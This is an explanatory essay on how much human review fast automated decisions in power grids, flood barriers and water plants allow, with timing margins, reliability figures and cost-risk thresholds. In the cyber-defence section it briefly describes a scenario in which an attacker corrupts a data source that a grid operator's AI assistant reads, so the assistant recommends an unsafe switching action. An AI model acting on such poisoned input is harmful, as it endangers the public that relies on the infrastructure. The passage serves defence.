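# Setting Ethical Limits for Fast Automated Decisions in Critical Infrastructure

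## What infrastructure decides automatically, and where people come in

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. Automatic equipment makes many of the decisions that keep these systems running, some faster than any person could approve them. On 9 August 2019, the frequency of Britain's electricity grid fell to 48.8 hertz after a lightning strike. Relays (switches that act on a measurement) then disconnected more than a million customers without anyone in a control room choosing them or giving the order.

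Frequency shows whether a grid is in balance. It falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and if it falls far enough, power stations shut down to prevent damage and the whole grid can go dark. Britain aims for 50 hertz. *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019), the British government's report on the disruption, says the grid had 1,000 megawatts of response that afternoon to cover a sudden loss of generation, but lost about 2,100 megawatts. Frequency dropped below the statutory minimum of 49.5 hertz. At 48.8 hertz, the first stage of automatic load shedding, called low frequency demand disconnection in Britain, cut about 973 megawatts of demand. The Independent described this as disconnecting about 5 per cent of demand to protect the rest.

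All this happened within 80 seconds of the lightning, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?*. Newcastle airport, two hospitals and a water treatment works were among the places that lost power. An operator can notice a good deal in 80 seconds, but would struggle to decide well which parts of the country should lose power. People had settled the order of disconnection long before.

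The relays are operational technology, meaning computers and devices that sense or control physical equipment. A mistake in operational technology can open a breaker or leave a floodgate up. The figure of 48.8 hertz is a setting, which is a number, order or weight fixed beforehand that determines what an automated system does. A limit is a rule that people set in advance to restrict what an automated system may do. The law partly determines which infrastructure counts as critical. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical infrastructure covers eleven sectors, including food production, space and public administration as well as energy and water (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026).

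### From milliseconds to hours

The fastest decisions on a grid protect it against faults. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit, relays detect the surge of current and open the breakers at the ends of the line before the equipment burns. In August 2019 this step worked and took under a tenth of a second, and involving a person would only have delayed it.

Load shedding and airliner collision warnings both operate on a scale of seconds. The standard collision warning system issues an instruction to climb or descend roughly 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. A pilot usually flies the manoeuvre, with enough time to comply but very little to deliberate.

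When there are minutes to act, people begin to make the decisions. A power line can carry more than its rating for a short while, but it heats up and expands, and if nobody relieves it in time, protection equipment disconnects it. Operators usually respond with redispatch, ordering some power stations to produce more and others less so that the flow shifts to other lines. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), whose team includes staff of grid, rail and air traffic operators, describe how grid engineers today look for a remedy by hand. The engineers choose among redispatch, changes to the network's connections, battery storage and cuts to consumption, and they check each idea in a simulator before they act. Railway controllers also have only minutes after an accident or a signal failure to decide which trains to slow, reroute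 or move to another platform.

Speed is only one reason to automate a decision. Designers may also distrust the decisions people would make in the middle of the night, under pressure to keep a port open and with a forecast that might be wrong. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam has two floating gates that must swing across a shipping channel and then sink. Closing it takes hours, and the decision rests on a storm surge forecast, so a committee would have time to meet. The Dutch still gave the decision to a computer, which starts the closure when the forecast for Rotterdam passes three metres above the national reference level.

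Each of these fast decisions depends on an earlier one that people made slowly. Engineers and regulators had time to consult, calculate and disagree when they wrote the thresholds for load shedding into the rules of the British grid. In that sense, the relay that operated in August 2019 carried out a decision people had made long before.

Old decisions can fit new events badly, though. The British frequency fell fast enough to trip still more small generators, because their protection reacts to the rate of change as well as the level. Each of those relays worked as set, but together they deepened the shortage. *GB POWER SYSTEM* reports that about 600 megawatts of generation on the local networks also went off at the moment of load shedding. This offset well over half of the intended relief from the 973 megawatts of demand that the relays removed.

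On 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding failed to prevent the collapse of the Iberian grid. It ran between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, as Enlit reported from the European investigation. The cascade had begun when excessive voltage knocked generators off the grid one after another, but the people who chose the load-shedding settings had planned for a shortage of generation. Shedding load does not lower excessive voltage, and it may raise it further, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage.

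The grid operator also doesn't choose every setting that matters to the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia that were drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts unexpectedly dropped off the network and switched to their own backup generators. That is about four times the demand that the British relays shed in 2019. According to PJM (2026), which runs the grid there, its operators and those of the utility Dominion had to respond quickly to the resulting imbalance and to spikes in voltage and frequency. They kept the system stable. But the switching happened on the customers' side of the meter, and PJM didn't propose new connection requirements for data centres and crypto-mining sites until September.

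### Four places for a person

Sharma and Pursiainen, who work on automation and on safety at the Arctic University of Norway, distinguish four modes of oversight and assign infrastructure tasks to each.

| Mode | What the person does | Tasks that Sharma and Pursiainen assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing at the time; the system acts within constraints that people fixed earlier | Millisecond load balancing; stopping cascades of electrical failures |
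| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance; steady running |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system can act | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network after a failure |
| Human in command | Sets the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crisis management; disaster recovery |

When a supervisor is "on the loop", an automated action goes ahead unless they step in, whereas a supervisor "in the loop" must approve the action first. This difference matters on a power grid, where doing nothing can be as harmful as doing the wrong thing. If a load-shedding scheme had to wait for approval, an absent or hesitant operator could lead to a blackout. But supervision on the loop depends on a person noticing problems in time, and the evidence on how well people monitor automation is not encouraging.

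Sharma and Pursiainen base these assignments on argument, drawing on crisis research, European law and international standards for the controllability of AI. They did not test the modes against each other. One of their conditions is also hard to reconcile with their own table. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, but nobody can interrupt a relay that clears a fault in under a tenth of a second. For such tasks they rely on engineers to assure safety in the design, for instance by putting conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls. This is reasonable, but it means that the assurance for the fastest tasks comes entirely from work people did beforehand.

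The term "in command" raises a similar difficulty. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve it mainly for crises, when the trade-offs are political and somebody has to answer for them. Their definition, however, fits ordinary load shedding just as well, because people set the threshold and the order, and the equipment acts only within them. People are in command of a relay in the years before it opens and out of the loop at the moment it does. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this when they describe the modes as complementary and say that a system may run several at once. Naming the mode therefore settles less than it seems to, since somebody could truthfully describe the disconnection of August 2019 as fully automated or as human policy.

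They argue for keeping people involved because AI systems handle the kind of uncertainty that appears in past data, and infrastructure crises often go beyond it. These crises are hard to anticipate because failures spread between electricity, communications and everything that depends on them. They also acknowledge that stress and overload narrow people's attention and make misjudgements more common, so neither the machine nor the operator is sufficient alone in a real emergency. They call the combination they want "bounded autonomy", and most of the difficulty is in setting the bounds.

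### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned controllers

How far a person can command a system in advance depends on how well they can predict what it will do, which varies with how the controller works.

The simplest case is fixed logic, such as a relay that opens when the frequency is at or below 48.8 hertz. An engineer can read the rule, test it on a bench and know what it will do for every input. Surprises come from combinations of such devices, as with the small generators in 2019, and from events the rule's designers did not consider.

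An optimiser calculates the best action for current conditions from an objective and constraints that people set, rather than choosing from a list of responses. The standard example is an electricity market's dispatch program, which searches every few minutes for the cheapest mix of generation that meets demand without overloading any line. Few people could work out the answer in their head, but the objective and constraints are written down for people to read, and an analyst who doubts a result can rerun the calculation with the same inputs.

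Trouble tends to start with those inputs, because an optimiser with sound constraints will still produce an answer from bad data, with no sign that anything is wrong. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous data entering the dispatch program. Staff looked for these errors with a rule-based check that was slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

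Nobody writes the rule that a learned controller follows. A training program adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match recorded examples or, in reinforcement learning, until its actions score highly in a simulator. The resulting controller may outperform anything an engineer could have written, but a person cannot read its policy from those numbers. Engineers therefore learn what it does mainly by testing it on cases, and a national grid has vastly more possible states than anyone can test. Dangerous emergencies are also rare, so the records contain few examples for training or testing. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an AI system facing conditions unlike its training may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

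Learned models also change, whereas a relay set to 48.8 hertz keeps that setting until somebody alters it. ERCOT expects to tune its models continually because the grid keeps evolving, sometimes very fast. Each retraining produces a somewhat different model, so test results from an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one.

The contrast is not absolute, since a small decision tree is also a learned model, and an engineer can read it as a series of if-then questions. For more opaque models, some explanation techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, and others show what change in the inputs would have led to a different output. ERCOT is optimistic about these methods and attributes slow adoption partly to models that its experts cannot interpret. Mussi and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that simple explanations often fall short because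 they require blind trust from the operator, and that operators need to probe a system themselves to learn where it fails. Explaining a past output also helps an investigator but does not guarantee anything about future outputs, which is a limitation for anyone who has to set limits beforehand.

### What AI does in control rooms now

Machine learning is mostly used to forecast and advise. By August 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was using two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the state's grid batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages several models, with a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff use the results to spot problems in the market. ERCOT was also developing a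 machine-learning tool to find the pricing errors that its rule-based check missed.

ERCOT's list of possible future uses goes much further. In an emergency, large language models could interpret the state of the grid and recommend actions, including load shedding, to operators, who would still decide what to do. According to the same paper, such models lack safety guardrails and adaptation to physical principles, and their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

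Reports from 2026 show similar but wider use. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Output that varies in quality or that nobody can audit is holding back broader use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. In New York State, utilities also use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, as King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. None of these uses involves opening a breaker, but state regulators were still concerned that reliance on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

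Planning is another active area. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for studies of new grid connections (Rod Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026). These studies don't have to be finished in seconds, and engineers can check the results before anyone builds anything.

Railways and air traffic control were at a similar stage when Mussi and colleagues described them in September 2025. Railway operators were exploring two designs. In one, an AI assistant and a human controller propose and check rescheduling options together. In the other, the system detects a disruption, chooses a response and carries it out. Controllers would then supervise the system instead of dispatching trains, reviewing its performance and adjusting settings such as delay thresholds or which trains have priority.

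Air traffic supervisors still had no integrated decision support for choosing when to split a busy sector of airspace in two or merge two quiet ones. Proposals for that task range from AI that acts only with a supervisor's consent to full automation in which people revise the plan after it has taken effect. Mussi and colleagues call for final decisions to stay under human supervision, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far such oversight is feasible.

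Learned systems have not generally taken over the fast decisions on grids, railways or in the air, and fixed relays still handle most of the tasks that leave no time for people. However, there is a fairly clear trend toward using AI in grid operations. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. PJM held its first conference on applying AI to its own work in October 2026, where a board member urged "responsible optimism", according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

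The distinction between advice and control is also less clear than job descriptions suggest. Dispatch programs take demand forecasts as an input. If a learned model supplies those forecasts, it helps determine which power stations run, even though nobody has installed a learned controller and no operator has delegated any decisions.

Whatever the kind of controller, people influence the fastest decisions mostly before the event, when they choose a threshold, an order of priority or a boundary that the system may not cross. It is debatable whether this counts as control. Somebody with time and authority made the choice and can answer for it, but that person did not know which hospital would be on the circuit that day, or that the voltage would be too high instead of the frequency too low.

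## Working out whether a person can review a decision in time

Whether a person can review an automated decision is, to begin with, a matter of subtraction. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. A reviewer spends part of it detecting the problem, part diagnosing it, part deciding what to do and part acting. The margin is whatever remains:

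margin = time budget − (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act)

If the margin is negative, requiring a person to approve the action guarantees that it comes too late. If the margin is positive, review is possible, but the person may still have less information than the machine.

A fairer comparison pairs the fastest credible event with a slow but competent operator, because a margin that looks comfortable for a typical event and a typical operator may disappear when a fast event meets a tired operator at four in the morning. The time to act also includes the time the machinery takes. The gates of the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam take up to two hours to fill with water and sink, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it. Even an instant decision to close the barrier has to come early enough to allow for that.

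A machine and a person can also divide the four steps. An airliner's collision warning system detects, diagnoses and decides, so the pilot only has to fly the manoeuvre in the seconds that remain.

### Three seconds on the British grid

The generators in large power stations spin in step with the grid, and their speed sets its frequency. When a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and the shortfall comes out of the energy of the machines still spinning, which slow down. Engineers call this store of energy inertia. They measure it in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA·s), which here mean the same as gigajoules. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

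fall in hertz per second = (lost power × 50) / (2 × stored rotational energy)

The 50 is the normal frequency. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning machine is proportional to the square of its speed, so a machine that slows by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of its energy.

A case in the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, confirms the formula. NESO calculates that losing 1.8 gigawatts with 90 GVA·s left makes the frequency fall by 0.5 hertz per second. If the grid loses 1.5 gigawatts with 102 GVA·s stored, the frequency falls by (1.5 × 50) / (2 × 102), or about 0.37 hertz per second. If nothing responds, it takes about 3.3 seconds to fall 1.2 hertz to 48.8 hertz, where automatic load shedding begins.

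An operator might need five seconds to notice the alarm, thirty to work out what has failed, twenty to choose which customers to disconnect and five to send the command. These invented, fairly generous figures add up to a minute, which gives a margin of about minus 57 seconds. Even an operator who did everything in ten seconds would be almost seven seconds late.

In practice, batteries and other fast reserves, which the example leaves out, start adding power as the frequency drops. NESO calculates that with 102 GVA·s stored, it would take a loss of at least 2 gigawatts to reach 48.8 hertz, so in normal operation the relays would not have to act on a loss of 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency can also fall faster than in the example, because a failed power station takes its own spinning mass with it. If this one took 10 GVA·s, the time would shrink to about 2.9 seconds. In either case, a person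 would not have time to approve the response.

NESO can gain more time by paying for more machines to spin. The table shows the same loss of 1.5 gigawatts at four minimum inertia levels that NESO has compared. The times come from the formula, and the costs are NESO's estimates for 2025/26.

| Minimum inertia | Rate of fall | Time to 48.8 Hz with no response | Yearly cost of frequency control |
|---|---|---|---|
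| 140 GVA·s | 0.27 Hz per second | 4.5 seconds | £524 million |
| 120 GVA·s | 0.31 Hz per second | 3.8 seconds | £266 million |
| 110 GVA·s | 0.34 Hz per second | 3.5 seconds | £198 million |
| 102 GVA·s | 0.37 Hz per second | 3.3 seconds | £170 million |

Going from the top row of the table to the bottom saves about £354 million a year and shortens the available time by 1.2 seconds, none of which a person could have used. To give an operator a full minute, the grid would need about 1,875 GVA·s of inertia, more than eighteen times the lowest level in the table. Fast equipment is much more cost-effective, and NESO estimates that another 200 megawatts of fast response would cost about £3.2 million a year. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, points out that any store of energy can serve in place of inertia if it is large enough and the grid can draw on it quickly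 enough.

Regulators, engineers and companies reviewed the change from 120 to 102 GVA·s at their own pace, over nearly fifteen months. The change takes about half a second off the time budget. NESO opened its consultation in March 2025. Ofgem, the energy regulator, held another, commissioned Bell's independent review and refused the proposal in December 2025. *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) records that Ofgem approved the change on 28 May 2026, after NESO had supplied more evidence. Before moving to 102 GVA·s, NESO must run the grid at 110 GVA·s for at least ten weeks.

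Bell also questions whether today's load-shedding scheme would still prevent a collapse on a grid with little inertia and many solar panels and small generators, because the relays that disconnect a district disconnect those too. He wants the industry to finish a fresh review during 2026. NESO points out that the scheme has operated twice since privatisation in 1990, in 2008 and 2019, without needless delay or overshoot. But both events came before NESO began lowering the minimum, so they are weak evidence about the grid it is moving to.

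### Why reactor designers don't count on quick operators

To allow for slow or mistaken operators, many countries require a reactor's designer to show that the plant stays safe for the first thirty minutes after an accident begins, even if nobody in the control room acts. The safety analysis can count on operator action only after that. Designers often have to allow longer for work outside the control room, because somebody has to walk there. In American practice, the delay depends on the kind of accident and the number of actions operators must take.

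Diagnosis is hardest in the first minutes of an emergency, when alarms arrive together and instruments may mislead. At Three Mile Island in 1979, automatic equipment correctly started pumping emergency cooling water into the reactor. The operators had time to act, but a water-level gauge led them to believe the system was too full. Within minutes they cut the flow back, and part of the core melted.

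Under the thirty-minute rule, designers may not rely on operators to act within the first thirty minutes, though operators may still do so. When calculating the margin, the regulator sets a cautious figure for the time a person needs, and the designer has to make that much time available, for example with automatic cooling or bigger water tanks. A grid designer usually cannot provide enough time for a person to respond to a sudden loss of power, and so has to automate the response.

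Nuclear engineers also estimate how often people make mistakes when they do have time. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, uses error rates from THERP, a standard nuclear method. These range from 1 in 1,000 for a highly trained operator spotting a simple signal to 6 in 10 for an untrained operator making a complex diagnosis. Such estimates can be grounds for excluding people from a decision even when there are hours to spare.

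### The Maeslant barrier: excluding people, then bringing them back

The operators of the Maeslant barrier, which protects about two million people, would have time to discuss a closure, but its designers automated the decision. The barrier was to fail no more than once in 1,000 closure requests. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, reports that this requirement led to a completely automatic closing procedure, to avoid failures caused by human error. Dutch water engineers still measure closure reliability as the chance of not closing per request, according to *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), an evaluation of the country's front-line flood barriers.

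A closure fails if any essential step fails, so the small chances of failure at each step add up. If even a highly trained operator misses a simple signal once in 1,000 times, that step alone uses up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for pumps or motors.

Experts at Rijkswaterstaat doubted the result soon after the barrier opened in 1997, and in 2000 the agency decided to redo the analysis. In 2003 the consultancy NRG estimated that the barrier would fail about once in 10 requests, a hundred times the allowed rate. Mooyaart attributes the gap mainly to the software and the organisation around it.

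The designers had estimated a single probability of failure for all the software together. NRG estimated one for each software task, and the lowest it could assign to a single task was already higher than the designers' figure for all of them. This was true even though the builders had checked parts of the decision software mathematically. Adding up errors step by step makes programs look unreliable, as it does with people.

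Such figures also rest heavily on judgement. Waasdorp found that the current analysis still takes its software figures from a method later researchers have criticised. When he rated the program that steers the dock doors one reliability class higher, the calculated chance of failure for the whole barrier fell by a fifth, although the barrier itself had not changed.

The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Automation had removed the operator from the closing procedure, but people still tested sensors, replaced parts and updated software. Studies that Waasdorp cites found that maintenance errors also account for a substantial share of incidents in nuclear plants. An apparent machine error during closing may therefore result from a mistake someone made months earlier.

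The 1 in 10 figure was calculated, not based on a count of actual failures. Rijkswaterstaat records that the barrier did not close for the first time until 2007, and it has still never faced the kind of storm it was designed for. The estimate could therefore be wrong in either direction, but it was detailed enough to convince the agency that it could not achieve 1 in 1,000.

Rijkswaterstaat then considered a looser requirement. A 2006 study found that allowing 1 failure in 100 requests would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike, and the agency adopted the 1-in-100 limit. This change weakened the original case against relying on people. The risk of error in a single simple human step uses up the whole allowance at 1 in 1,000, but only a tenth of it at 1 in 100.

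A 2005 analysis put the barrier's chance of failure at 4 in 100 without human repair, which did not meet even the looser requirement. Rijkswaterstaat's two main improvements were to organise maintenance around calculated risk and to formally restore a role for people, who could now repair or work around failed hardware and software during a closure. To meet the looser requirement through repair alone, staff would have to rescue three out of every four closures that would otherwise fail.

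The designers had excluded people to make the system more reliable, overlooking that people could correct failures as well as cause them. Adding people improved the system because they served as a backup to the equipment. Suppose a person fails 25 times in 100 and the equipment fails 4 times in 100. If the closure cannot start without the person's approval, both must succeed, and the closure fails 28 times in 100. If the person steps in only after the equipment has failed, the closure fails only when both fail, which happens once in 100 times. These figures assume that the two fail independently, which might not be true in a violent storm.

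Mooyaart later asked five experts to look for the best improvements to the barrier as the 2005 analysis described it, starting from a checklist of 85. They ranked human recovery from software failures first. Human error accounted for less than 5 per cent of the calculated failures, so it was screened out before the experts met. Most of the total came from software, hardware and shared causes that disable several identical parts at once. The designers had thus succeeded in removing almost all human error from the closing procedure, but a person on the spot might fix most of the failures that remained. The experts had the benefit of hindsight, since Rijkswaterstaat had already introduced such repairs.

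Repairs must also fit into the time available. The repair times that mattered most in the 2005 analysis included 5 hours, 24 hours and 168 hours. A crew may be able to finish a five-hour repair between the forecast and the surge, but not one that takes a week. The experts' third choice was to jack up the gates' pivot joints earlier in the procedure, which would presumably leave more time to deal with a fault.

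It is uncertain how well staff would repair the barrier in a real storm. Analysts work out which combinations of faults would stop it from closing, then lower the estimated chance of failure wherever staff have a repair procedure. Waasdorp found that nobody had checked the assumed success rates against the staff's actual performance. He simulated different levels of training around the official figure of 1 in 100, and with untrained staff the chance of failure ranged as high as 35 in 100. He took the error rates from the nuclear industry, so the results show how much training matters but don't measure how well the Dutch crews perform. His consultation with four experts put decision-making errors among the larger risks missing from the official analysis, though one of the four thought human decisions made the barrier more likely to close.

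The barrier has often missed the 1 in 100 requirement in later assessments. Rijkswaterstaat has since added a second way to control the system that fills the gates with water. Its own reliability experts say the analysis, with more than 1,200 pages of fault diagrams, misses important kinds of failure and is too poor to validate. The computer still decides when to close the barrier, and nobody has to approve the closure. People have come back as supervisors and repairers, and whenever flooding threatens, a team is on hand to watch the process and intervene if necessary.

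### When software may cut off a water plant

In cyber defence, the attacker determines how much time there is to review a decision. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, concludes that AI lowers the cost of attacks, widens the pool of attackers and shortens the time defenders have to respond. It proposes judging defences partly by the time from detection to containment, which is roughly the time people need to respond.

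Suppose a security analyst at a water company needs twenty minutes to confirm an alert and cut a connection. If an intruder takes six hours to get from an office computer to the pump controls, the analyst has more than five and a half hours to spare. If AI helps the intruder do it in ten minutes, the analyst will be ten minutes too late, and only software can cut the connection in time.

A negative margin is a reason to automate only if acting wrongly is better than acting late, and that depends on what "isolating the plant" means. It might mean blocking one user account, or separating the plant's control network from the office network and the internet. After separation, local controllers can keep treating and pumping water, but the company loses remote monitoring and has to send staff to the site. Isolation might also mean stopping treatment or pumping altogether. Doing that by mistake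 could leave hospitals and fire crews without water, and low pressure can draw contamination into the pipes.

A simple rule compares the costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, D the harm that immediate isolation prevents in a real attack, and C the cost of isolating a healthy plant. Isolation without asking is worthwhile, on average, when

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose a successful attack would do £5 million of harm. If needlessly cutting outside connections costs £20,000 in call-outs and lost monitoring, software should do it whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.4 per cent. If needlessly halting supply costs £2 million, the threshold is about 29 per cent. An alert from a detector whose alerts are genuine one time in 100 could justify cutting connections but not halting supply. These numbers are invented, and money can't fully measure the harm from losing water,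 but the thresholds are so far apart that one permission to "isolate" should not cover both actions.

The rule also does not account for false alarms that an attacker causes on purpose. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an intruder corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant reads, so that the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An attacker could use the same method to make defensive software cut off a healthy plant, without having to reach the pumps. Thapa and colleagues recommend detection at machine speed, but they also count machine-speed autonomy among the threats to human control. They propose limiting what an AI system may do through narrow permissions, a way to reverse its actions and human approval for some of them.

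A water plant could sensibly let software cut outside connections by itself, provided the water keeps flowing and staff can quickly restore them. Halting the water supply would need a person's approval. Dangerous chemical dosing may leave no time for approval, so the plant needs a fixed on-site cut-off that works without the network.

Stored water can make it easier to let software decide even to halt treatment. A plant with eight hours of treated water in its tanks can stop treatment without customers noticing right away. An analyst who needs twenty minutes cannot review the decision before the software acts, but can reverse it long before the tanks run dry. The review must then fit within the time before a wrong isolation does harm, and so must restarting the plant. If the company has run the site remotely for years and nobody there remembers how to start it by hand, eight hours may not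 be enough.

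## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Every threshold is a trade-off between cost and harm. A grid operator that buys more reserve disconnects customers less often but charges everyone more, and no affordable amount of reserve brings the chance of disconnection to zero. The Dutch made a similar trade when they loosened the failure requirement for the Maeslant barrier and accepted that some dikes would have to be raised. Because the equipment acts without human approval, somebody has to decide beforehand how much to spend on reducing the risk, without knowing who will be harmed.

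### Putting a price on a power cut

Economists compare the two sides by expressing both in money. For electricity they use the value of lost load, an estimate in money of the harm done by each unit of electricity not supplied. In an invented example, relays cut off 750 megawatt-hours (MWh) of supply, and the value of lost load is £20,000 per MWh. The event costs:

750 × £20,000 = £15 million

Suppose such events happen once in 10 years on average, and extra reserve would reduce them to once in 30 years. The reserve is then worth:

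£15 million × (1/10 − 1/30) = £1 million a year

The operator should keep buying reserve, one block at a time, while each block costs less than the harm it prevents. The threshold is the point at which the next block would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

The answer depends heavily on the £20,000 figure. When the British government set a standard in 2013 for having enough power stations, it used about £17,000 per MWh, an average of survey answers from households and small businesses. The businesses valued each unit much more highly than the households did. The wording of the question also matters, because people usually want far more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one. In his review for Ofgem, Bell says the harm also depends on what customers are using the electricity for, what alternatives they have and how long the cut lasts. The reserve in the example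 is worth £300,000 a year at £6,000 per MWh and £2 million at £40,000, so an operator who could buy it for £800,000 would do so only at the higher value.

Because the formula values harm by the amount of electricity not supplied, it gives some harms little or no value. A home oxygen machine might use 0.3 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so at £20,000 per MWh, an hour without it counts as £6 of harm. In August 2019, some trains near London stopped because their own protection systems reacted to low grid frequency. Passengers were stranded, but the trains' power supply stayed on, so the formula values that harm at zero.

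Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that analysts are free to add deaths and stranded passengers as separate items. They can also point out that an operator that declines to put a value on such harms still implies one through what it buys or refuses to buy.

### Ceilings on risk, and costs that are grossly too high

A limit on individual risk protects each person, whatever the total cost. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further attention. Both figures are the same regardless of a person's income.

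To apply the ceiling to load shedding, suppose that it happens once in 10 years, cuts off one customer in 20, and kills 1 in 1,000 of the disconnected people who rely on medical equipment at home. If the relays cut districts at random, such a person's yearly risk is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 200,000. If they always cut the same districts first, a person living there faces a yearly risk of 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is at the ceiling. The expected number of deaths across the country could be the same in both cases, so a cost-benefit total would not show the difference.

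A ceiling doesn't specify how far below it risk should be, though. It also doesn't reflect how many people could die at once. Most governments regard a hundred deaths in one accident as worse than a hundred deaths in separate accidents, so some add a limit on large accidents.

British safety law also requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the benefit. The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. Engineers often express "grossly" as a multiple, and official guidance has suggested multiples from about 2 for a low risk to about 10 for a high one. With a multiple of 3, an operator should pay up to £3 million for the reserve in the example, so a reserve priced at £2 million would fail the cost-benefit test but pass this one. The margin makes some allowance for harms left out of the calculation,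 but nobody has settled what the multiple should be.

All these methods need estimates of how often events happen, and those estimates may be poor. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the British government on how much generating capacity to buy, reviews a method that doesn't use probabilities. NESO considers a range of scenarios and calculates the "regret" of each possible purchase, meaning its extra cost compared with the best purchase for that scenario. It then picks the purchase whose worst regret is smallest. The result depends strongly on which scenarios NESO includes, since one extreme scenario can shift it. Since 2025 NESO has also added a risk premium to the result. The panel supports the premium but calls it ad hoc, so the method still involves a good deal of judgement.

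### How Britain came to accept one disconnection in 30 years

After the August 2019 disconnections, Britain began requiring its grid operator to publish a regular Frequency Risk and Control Report. The operator uses the report to weigh the cost of controlling frequency against the risk of large deviations, and to propose a policy for Ofgem to approve. The cut in minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA·s came from the 2025 edition, which estimated the saving at £96 million a year and also proposed buying more fast reserve.

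NESO starts its risk calculation by setting a policy, meaning a minimum inertia and an amount of reserve. For each of several frequency levels, it then works out the largest sudden loss of power the grid could survive without the frequency passing that level. Next it lists the events that might cause a loss, including single power station failures, network faults that also trip small generators, and several failures close together. Finally, it adds up the yearly chances of all the events that would exceed each limit.

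NESO estimated that the frequency would fall far enough to trigger load shedding once in 25.83 years at the new minimum and once in 25.89 years at the old, higher one. By these figures, keeping the old minimum would prevent about one disconnection in 11,000 years and cost £96 million a year. No plausible value of lost load could justify that, so the dispute was mainly about whether the estimates were right.

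The case for extra fast reserve is less clear-cut. The table gives NESO's estimates for a grid with the new minimum inertia.

| Extra fast reserve | Extra cost per year | Frequency falls below 49.2 Hz | Frequency falls to 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.61 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.23 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years |
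| 300 MW | £4.84 million | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years |

NESO chose 200 megawatts because the benefit in the third column tails off after that, and because it wanted the market for fast reserve to grow before larger power stations connect. But a fall to 49.2 hertz doesn't trigger load shedding, and the last column barely changes. If preventing load shedding were the only benefit, spending £3.23 million a year to reduce its frequency from once in 26 years to once in 30 would make sense only if each event did roughly £600 million of harm. The invented event above, which is about the size of the one in 2019, cost £15 million.

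The rare case in which load shedding fails and the whole grid collapses could account for the difference. If a national blackout left 30,000 megawatts of demand without power for a day, it would cost £14.4 billion at £20,000 per MWh. If load shedding failed to stop the collapse one time in 25, the average harm each time load shedding began would be about £590 million, and the reserve would be roughly worth its price. If it failed one time in 1,000, the reserve would be far too expensive on these grounds. The value of the reserve therefore depends on how reliable load shedding is, which NESO did not estimate. The last full review of the scheme was in 2001, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), and the next is due to start in 2026.

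NESO also considered buying enough reserve to cover every combination of near-simultaneous failures in its model. This would have cost about £20 million a year and, in the model, reduced disconnections from one every 26 years to none. Declining this option implies that avoiding a disconnection is worth less than about £500 million. But NESO also declined because it would sometimes have needed up to 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, more than the market could supply.

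#### Where the estimates came from

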